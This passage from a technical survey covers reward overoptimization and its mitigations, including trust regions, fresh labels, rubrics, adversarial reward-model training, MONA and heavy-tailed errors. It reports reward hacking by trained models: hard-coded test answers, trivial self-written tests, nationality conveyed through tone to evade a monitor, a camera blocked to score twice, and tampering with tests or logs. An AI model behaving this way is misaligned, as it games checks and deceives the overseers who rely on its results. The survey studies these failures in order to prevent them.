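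Because the trust region moves with the policy, small steps add up, as in the earlier example of 25 updates. How fast they add up depends on their directions. Suppose a policy picks a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts the mean. A shift of m gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a step of 0.01 nats moves the mean by 0.141. After 100 steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the policy is 100 nats from where it started, even though the divergences of the individual steps sum to only 1 nat.

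In this model, k aligned steps of δ nats each end k²δ nats from the starting point. If every step were at right angles to the others, the total would be only kδ, or 1 nat for the same 100 steps. Training with a fixed reward seems to be closer to the aligned case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when it wasn't penalized. TRPO's robots trained for 200 updates, which would total 400 nats if every step were aligned.

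Designers who want to limit total drift need a separate restraint, such as a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. GRPO's standard objective includes both such a penalty and PPO's clipping. Small updates may still help indirectly. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's limit on each update appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, but they didn't know why.

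### The case for fresh labels

Small steps help more if designers measure the true objective again between steps. They can have people compare the latest policy's responses, add those comparisons to the evaluator's training data, and continue optimizing against the retrained evaluator. The trusted region then moves with the policy. With the new labels, designers can also restore the check that TRPO leaves out by comparing the gain the proxy predicted with the gain people see.

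Gao and colleagues estimated how much this should help. They started from their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that designers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. One round covers d/k, so it gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up k such rounds gives

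$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

Relabeling therefore adds βd ln k. At a fixed total distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69βd. The α term doesn't change, so relabeling doesn't recover the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

This calculation assumes that distances add up, as they do for aligned steps in the normal model, where 100 steps with d = 0.1 lead to d = 10. It also assumes that α and β stay the same, so that each new reward model is as useful to the current policy as the first one was to the initial policy.

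The second assumption is very optimistic. If it held, designers could stop each round at its peak and gain the same amount every time, so four rounds would give four times the improvement of one, at 16 times the KL divergence. Gains would also grow without limit as designers split a fixed distance into more rounds, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and leave finding that number to later work.

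### Tests of repeated feedback

There is good evidence that fresh labels help. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its reward models were less reliable at high scores, and attributes this to a lack of data there. The researchers had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, mixed these comparisons with the old data, and trained new reward models and policies.

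To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and 15,000 comparisons of responses from earlier trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

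However, the reward model's task became harder. The final model matched people's choices on 74% of comparisons from the original dataset, 70% of those on selected responses, and 67% of those on responses from trained policies. As responses improve, the differences between them become harder to judge, which is a reason to doubt that α and β stay constant. Crowdworkers' ratings still did not match the reward models' predictions.

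Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and most proxies had 70 million. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the reference policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. Beyond about 200 nats, policies from the first round had negative gold scores, while those from the fourth round stayed positive. This was true even when the researchers kept the amount of training data constant, so part of the benefit came from the data being fresh. But for most methods the gains became smaller after three rounds,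 and some overoptimization remained after four.

Continuing from the previous policy worked much worse than restarting. The continued policies began each round further from the reference policy, and their responses had become less varied. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from a blend of the previous policy and its own starting point improved results steadily but never matched a full restart. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might match it with more rounds or larger reward models.

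The diminishing gains are evidence against the assumption of constant coefficients, but the experiment isn't a direct test of the formula. The formula describes a policy that continues from round to round. The most successful policies restarted each round, so their distances did not accumulate. The policies that continued had already passed their peak gold score when new labels arrived. A fairer test would split one run into shorter rounds and relabel before the gold score falls.

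A corrected evaluator may also be valid only up to about the amount of optimization designers used while correcting it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. In most cases, performance held up under longer training, but in a blood glucose task it deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than it had during the correction. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps used during the correction.

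### Limits for language models

Much of the work on trust regions in 2026 concerns language models that learn to reason, where each token is an action and a program checks the final answer. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that PPO's clipping suits these models badly because it is too strict with rare tokens and too loose with common ones. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio of new to old probability is 3, far outside the usual clipping range, although only 0.2% of the probability has moved. A rise from 80% to 95% moves 15% of the probability, but the ratio is 1.19 and clipping has no effect. The paper's alternative limits the divergence between the old and new distributions over the next token. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that this method ignores a token only if the divergence is already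 over the limit and the update would increase it.

Limits on single tokens can allow a large change in a whole response. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every ratio is well within PPO's range, but the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. *EPIC* (2026) therefore bases its limits on the product of the ratios up to each token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using the same threshold at every position in a response.

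Very tight limits cause problems too. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) tried requiring the average ratio over a response (the geometric mean) to be between 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. The method now discards a response only if the average drift of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

Other methods vary the limit with the training signal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, start from a simplified problem in which the policy maximizes rA minus a penalty of (b/2)(r − 1)². The best ratio is then 1 + A/b, so a larger advantage justifies a larger change. Their clipping limit for an answer with advantage A is

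$$\epsilon=0.2+0.1\tanh(A)+0.1\cdot4p(1-p)$$

where p is the share of correct answers to the same question. The function tanh keeps the middle term between −0.1 and 0.1, and the last term is largest when half the answers are correct. If four of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and a limit of about 0.38, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −1 and a limit of about 0.22.

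On four mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 51.5% of questions correctly on average, compared with 47.1% for GRPO with a fixed limit of 0.2 and 48.7% with a fixed limit of 0.28. With another model, however, the fixed limit of 0.28 did better than this method on one benchmark. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets limits for each question, because fixed limits clip the few correct answers to a hard question about as often as the many correct answers to an easy one.

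These methods rely more on the reward, which makes sense when the reward reliably checks the answer. But if a flawed reward model greatly overrates an answer, that answer would have a large advantage and so would get one of the widest limits.

### Restraining extreme ratios

TRPO's limit can allow large relative increases in the probability of rare actions. If an action's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, it becomes 100 times as likely, but the divergence TRPO measures is only 0.0095 nats, which is within the usual limit of 0.01.

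*Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the overlap between two policies. The overlap is the sum of $\sqrt{\pi(a)\,\pi'(a)}$ over all actions, which is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with no action in common. One version of the method penalizes lost overlap, which is equivalent to penalizing the average of (1 − √r)². Another clips √r instead of r, so a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for √r allows r to vary between 0.64 and 1.44.

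The table compares how strongly four measures respond to the rise from 0.01% to 1%. The overlap and chi-squared figures are rescaled so that all four measures would give the same value for a small change spread over common actions.

| Measure | Size of the change |
| --- | --- |
| KL, averaged under the old policy (TRPO) | 0.0095 |
| Lost overlap | 0.016 |
| KL, averaged under the new policy | 0.036 |
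| Chi-squared | 0.49 |

The overlap penalty is therefore stricter than TRPO's measure in this case, but much weaker than chi-squared. The clipped version shares PPO's weakness: it removes the incentive to exceed the limit but doesn't enforce the limit. A simulated humanoid trained with the clipped version kept improving over 10 million steps, while one trained with PPO stopped improving early. Trivedi and colleagues tested their methods on continuous control tasks like this one, not on language models.

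### Imitating successes

Many developers improve a language model by generating answers, keeping the successful ones and training the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this procedure, when carried out exactly, solves a trust-region problem. It finds the policy with the highest surrogate objective among those whose chi-squared divergence from the old policy is within a limit set by the data.

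The radius depends on how much the choice of action matters. In each state, the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies equals the relative gain in success from choosing the next action by the new policy. Both equal the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. Suppose the old policy chooses equally often between one action that succeeds 20% of the time and another that succeeds 80% of the time. The better action produces 80% of the successes, so the new policy chooses it 80% of the time. The success rate rises from 50% to 68%, a relative gain of 0.36, and the chi-squared divergence is also 0.36.

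Exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, but it may raise it only slightly. If the success rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, the new policy hardly differs from the old one, and the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. Russo regards this as a safe way to fail, because designers can see that the policy has barely changed.

For a single decision, a quantilizer is a special case in which "success" means scoring in the top fraction q. The chi-squared divergence is then 1/q − 1, or 9 for q = 10%.

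The guarantee applies only to the definition of success that designers use. Russo also works out what happens when that definition is a proxy. In each state, the immediate gain in true success, relative to the gain from using the true definition, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{influence of actions on the proxy}}{\text{influence of actions on true success}}}\;\times\;\text{correlation}$$

where "influence" is the variance ratio above and the correlation is between the proxy and true advantages of the old policy's actions. If actions have four times as much influence on the proxy and the correlation is 0.5, the proxy does exactly as well as the true definition. If the correlation is negative, the true success rate falls.

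Developers often define success as a score above some threshold, and a high threshold can make the correlation negative. In Russo's simulation, one of 100 options reliably earned about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often gave results near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds favored the reliable option and worked better than the true objective. Very high thresholds favored the most erratic options because those occasionally scored close to 1. Average performance then fell below the original policy's.

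## Fifth view: improve the evaluator and keep plans within its reach

Quantilizers, penalties, pessimism and trust regions all restrain the optimizer. Some researchers would rather leave it strong and enlarge the trusted region, so that the highest-scoring behavior is good. Developers can do this by collecting fresh labels during training, training the evaluator on the best responses, searching for its mistakes before the policy finds them, or using a program to check the answers. If the evaluator still can't judge an agent's long plans, developers can change the training so that the agent gains nothing from plans its overseer can't follow.

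### Why accuracy at the top matters most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which of a reward model's mistakes do the most damage. They describe each response by its true rank, from 0 for the reference policy's worst response to 1 for its best. The proxy scores cover the same range, but some responses are in the wrong order. As before, training with a KL penalty of strength β weights each response by $e^{u/\beta}$, where u is its proxy score. If t(u) is the true rank of responses with score u, the average true rank after training is

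$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half.

Suppose one proxy reverses the order of the worse half of responses, and another reverses the better half. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but they have very different effects on the average true rank.

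| β | KL divergence (nats) | No mistakes | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Mistakes in ranking the worse half of responses hardly matter. When the proxy reverses the order of the better half, the true rank rises and then falls back almost to 0.5, the reference policy's average. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy can come close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence even if it ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly.

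However, a high score doesn't guarantee a good response. Suppose a proxy ranks 99% of responses correctly but gives the worst 1% the highest scores. It still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, but the average true rank falls from 0.81 at 1.3 nats of optimization pressure to 0.01 at 5.2 nats. An evaluator therefore has to rank excellent responses correctly and also avoid giving high scores to bad ones.

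Benchmark accuracy may not reveal either problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually contain other models' responses, while in training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses.

### Training on excellent responses

A policy rarely produces excellent responses before training, so developers have few examples of them for training the reward model. They can take examples from a stronger model, but the reward model may learn to recognize that model's style. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such responses to an ordinary reward model's training data, the reward model did not guide the policy any better. Other researchers have succeeded with far larger datasets.

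Zhang and colleagues used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric, then compared two strong responses and added criteria that separated them. For one medical question, two responses had tied, so it added a criterion that only one of them met: the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

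The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model against each kind of rubric. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more diverse set from several strong models. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of responses, counting ties as errors.

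| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Win rate, health (%) | Win rate, finance (%) | Accuracy, stronger responses (%) | Accuracy, weaker responses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

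Great pairs mainly improved accuracy on stronger responses, and win rates rose with it, as the theory predicts. The last row fits less well, because win rates rose while accuracy on stronger responses fell slightly. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, so the win rates measure how well the training results matched GPT-4.1's judgments. But the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, performance with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The best rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

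Rubrics can also fail, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers met 42.5% of the "contains this" criteria after training, up from 27.6% before, but only 49.6% of the "avoids this" criteria, down from 51.6%. Answers also became longer and included more incorrect claims, though the paper doesn't establish what caused this.

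The model that checks the criteria can also be wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) evaluated a rubric-trained model with two judges. According to a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the model gained 17.7 points on rubric coverage and lost 8.2 on physicians' criteria. According to an unrelated judge, it gained only 5.5 points and lost 28.1. Training also increased the share of physicians' criteria that the related judge accepted and the unrelated one rejected from 27.5% to about 45%, apparently because the policy had learned to satisfy the kind of judge that graded it.

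A different reward can correct some of the imbalance. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewards precision by predicting which sentences in an answer are necessary. With this reward, the share of "avoids this" criteria that answers met rose 5.7 points, whereas it fell 3.2 points with the standard coverage reward. The gain on "contains this" criteria was nearly as large as with the coverage reward.

### Searching for bad responses with high scores

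In adversarial training, developers search for bad responses that the evaluator overrates, label them as bad, add them to the training data and retrain the evaluator.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search. They trained a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack, R₂ the score from the other model, and T the average R₁ score of ordinary responses to the prompt. The attacking policy's reward is

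$$\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

λ is usually greater than 1, so that the search favors responses the other model considers terrible. C is large enough that a response always earns less if it fails to fool the first model.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models, and human judges compared the resulting responses with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to the response that the judges thought was worse.

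| Reward model | Ordinary overoptimization (% successful) | Adversarial search (% successful) | Example of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20 | 100 | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 24 | 83 | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18 | 79 | High scores for text without punctuation |

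Each figure comes from about 50 comparisons. With a language model as the judge, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model was only 24%, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such judges may also be fooled.

To repair a reward model, they paired each successful attack with a better-than-average ordinary response and automatically labeled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again.

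Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a test with a gold reward model, the peak improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The repaired model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which fits the earlier calculation that a few badly overrated responses hardly affect average accuracy.

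In this study, the search stopped finding new faults after two rounds of repair, and further rounds brought little benefit. But the search, like an ensemble, misses mistakes that the reward models share. Using many more than 1,000 attack pairs also made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The whole process took about 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

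A stronger policy may find faults that the attacking policy missed. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that keeps searching for faults throughout training. A language model compares high- and low-scoring responses and describes each flaw it finds that the reward model seems to favor, and the method turns these flaws into penalties.

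### Capping or flattening the score

Designers can also cap scores so that extreme ones earn no extra reward. In the earlier example, a one-in-10,000 response scored 5 points more than the others, and the best policy under a KL penalty of 0.25 almost always gave that response. If a cap limits its advantage to 1 point, the best policy gives it only 0.5% of the time.

A flattened score goes further and treats all responses above some threshold as equally good. With a KL penalty, training then makes every passing response more likely by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, the best policy approaches a random draw from the reference policy's passing responses, which is what a quantilizer does. If the evaluator is wrong about 1% of the passing responses, the policy gives a bad response at most 1% of the time. This protection depends on the penalty, because without it a policy that always gives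 one of those bad responses also gets the maximum score.

A policy can also learn to exploit small score differences that don't reflect quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that a continuous score ranks almost every pair of responses, even when both are equally good. Leading reward models can be oversensitive in this way even though they agree with human preferences on up to 94% of benchmark pairs. Rounding scores to a few levels would remove many of these small differences.

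*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example of how training can make this worse. A reward model gave the equivalent answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" scores of 7.719 and 7.469, though not necessarily in that order. A method that treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one would widen this gap, which reflects only wording. The paper's alternative counts both answers as good because both score above a baseline of 5.375. Trying to sharpen distinctions between excellent responses carries the same risk when the responses don't really differ in quality.

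Caps and thresholds can't correct an evaluator's wrong judgments. A bad response that passes still counts as a success, and a low threshold discards information about which good responses are best. An agent may also take extreme measures to make sure it passes, as in the example of the cauldron-filling agent.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned evaluator with a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step. These checks are rarely wrong about whether a response meets the specification, so a strong search has few errors to exploit.

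The specification may still differ from what the designers want. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program will face. A formal theorem may not express what the mathematician meant. If its assumptions contradict one another, a proof checker will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion.

In the blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a case from Google DeepMind experiments published in 2025. A language model had to write code that would pass a set of tests. In some runs it wrote a long chain of if-else statements that recognized each test input and returned the expected output, which met the specification without solving the general problem. Hidden tests would catch this particular trick, and a penalty on long code also made it less rewarding. Wang and colleagues note that agents with access to the testing system may instead rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs.

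Most tasks also have no checkable, rule-based reward like those in mathematics and coding, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

### Rewarding only plans that the overseer can follow

The methods above need a person or program to recognize bad behavior. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider what to do when nobody can. They compare the strategies that experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Better evaluators widen the spotlight, but a strong search may still go beyond it. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the reward for going beyond it.

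Because ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, an early action can pay off by making a later evaluation easier to fool, even if the overseer never understands the connection. MONA chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, because an overseer who sees that a step will help later can approve it now. A plan that only works for reasons the overseer can't see earns nothing extra.

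In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a solution and received a reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and held back 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

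Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the solution earned later. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote correct but trivial tests. On a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote varied tests and sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agents did better on separate high-quality tests.

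In the second experiment, the model summarized loan applications and then used only its summary to decide whether to accept them. Nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

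The ordinary agents scored almost perfectly, and the monitor rarely penalized them. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. When a Welsh and an English applicant had the same finances, the agents wrote a neutral summary for the Welsh applicant and a more doubtful one for the English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had no effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were much the same. So the short horizon seems to have made the difference, rather than the monitor.

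The third experiment used a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

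### What the approval may depend on, and what it costs

These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval must therefore reflect how good a step looks in advance rather than how well it turns out.

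Better forecasts can lead an overseer to approve work without knowing why it will be rewarded. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary. Approval is safest when it depends only on how the overseer would finish the task, but this also restricts the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to estimate how useful a step is for an agent that will continue the task itself.

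In theory, MONA need not lose any performance. If approval equals the true future value of each step under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But it will usually miss strategies that are excellent for reasons nobody can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder. MONA probably couldn't have learned that move. The researchers think current systems probably don't need MONA and propose it for much more capable ones.

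Learned approval may reduce performance much more. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid task with the output of two small classifiers, one for intended behavior and one for cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

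MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as flattery and the if-else code. Designers have to make each step small enough to evaluate, which may be hard for a very capable agent. MONA does not guarantee protection against longer schemes either, because a series of steps that each look good may still end in one. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, a reader asked whether training would just produce actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. One reply recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action but not the later outcomes, which would catch many simple errors.

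## Is staying close to known behavior enough?

Quantilizers, penalties on drift and most forms of pessimism assume that a policy close to known behavior can't do much harm. That assumption can fail if a few rare responses have errors so large that a tiny change in their probability dominates the average score, or if the known behavior is less safe than the designers think.

### Large gains in score at almost no KL cost

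*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the first problem. It treats the proxy as the true value plus an error and asks what a limit on KL divergence guarantees. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

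Their first theorem says that if the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score, however high, within any KL budget, however small. The proof constructs this policy. Pick a threshold t and a gain c, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. If F(t) is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t, the KL cost is about

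$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at least c.

Suppose the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and c is 10. Scores above t then average 1.5t, so the gain is about 15.

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | New chance | Gain in average score | KL cost (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
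| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of about 10 would require close to 10 nats at any high threshold. For normally distributed scores, the number of nats required would rise with the threshold.

When the true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the reference policy. The new policy therefore gains unlimited proxy reward but almost no true value, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Despite the name, this result is about as good as not optimizing at all. If the true value is also heavy-tailed, its average could fall a long way, because a KL limit hardly restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity.

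The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. At a threshold of 1,000, the reference policy gives a suitable response once in a billion tries, so a run that grades 300,000 responses would probably not find one by chance. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same results, objected that rewards large enough to matter would stand out as outliers during training. The post had said it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by its actions, and the author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worries about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

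Kwa and colleagues think the problem is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then make its rare hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or by letting ordinary quality decline. Once most of the score comes from hacks, a decline in ordinary quality lowers the score less.

A bounded score prevents this. If scores run from 0 to 1, as with pass-or-fail checks, a move of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.07. But some objectives are themselves heavy-tailed. If designers clip the profits and losses used to score a stock-trading agent, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

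### Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the true value V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. A short calculation shows why, at least for tails lighter than exponential. The exponential weight that a KL penalty gives each response splits into two factors:

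$$e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

Since X is independent of V, the second factor affects every level of quality equally. The policy therefore reaches the same average true value as it would if the designers had optimized the true objective with the same β. The errors use up some of the KL divergence but do no other damage.

This result depends on independence, which real evaluators probably violate. One counterexample in the paper has a standard normal true value. The evaluator is exact for unusually good or bad responses, but adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to those within one standard deviation of the average. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and all the tails are light. Yet extreme scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so under ever harder selection the average quality approaches 1 and stays there. (The paper gives the limit as 0,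 but better responses in the middle group need less luck to score highly, so selection favors the top of that group.)

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case for best-of-n. If the proxy's errors vary most among bad responses, the highest scores come from bad responses as n grows, even when the errors are normally distributed. In four of six simulations of this kind, with n up to 512, the true reward peaked and then clearly fell. The largest fall was 1.94, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, and it left best-of-n worse than a random draw. In one of those four simulations, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

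Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why the gold score rose and then fell in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. They also mention other possible explanations, including that OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed errors.

When errors are independent of quality, their tails determine how much we can learn from a very high score. Suppose half of all answers are correct and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The table shows the likelihood of a given score for a correct answer divided by its likelihood for a wrong one.

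| Error distribution | Score of 5 | Score of 100 | Share correct as scores rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 | about 10⁴³ | approaches 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | stays at 73% |
| Power law, density falling as 1/t⁴ | 2.4 | 1.04 | returns to 50% |

Gui and colleagues prove this three-way pattern for bounded true rewards in general. With heavy-tailed errors, the average quality of best-of-n may rise at first, but it returns to that of a single random draw as n grows.

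### Which limits survive heavy tails

Other measures of distance are much larger than the KL divergence for the policies in the first table. At a threshold of 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, and the policy makes the extreme responses 10 trillion times as likely as before. A limit on either the chi-squared divergence or the increase in likelihood would rule this policy out.

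Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which includes all three. A number called the order sets how heavily each measure penalizes large probability ratios. The measure approaches KL as the order approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and equals the logarithm of the largest ratio at infinite order. They prove that bounding the divergence at any order above 1 limits the gain in score when the chance that the score exceeds t falls roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$, even if θ is below 1, which makes the tail heavy.

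Power-law tails can be heavier still, and a chi-squared limit works only if the scores have finite variance. If the chance of exceeding t is $t^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite, and the same construction with t = 10¹⁰ gains 30 points at a chi-squared divergence of only 0.001. A cap on probability ratios, such as a quantilizer's, works as long as the average score is finite. Switching to occupancy measures catches drift that builds up over many steps, but it doesn't help with heavy tails if the designers still use KL.

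The cap on ratios limits the damage from errors but doesn't ensure much gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues also analyze selection above a threshold, as in a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. In that case, a quantilizer can still gain true value with a moderate q but gains almost none when q is very small.

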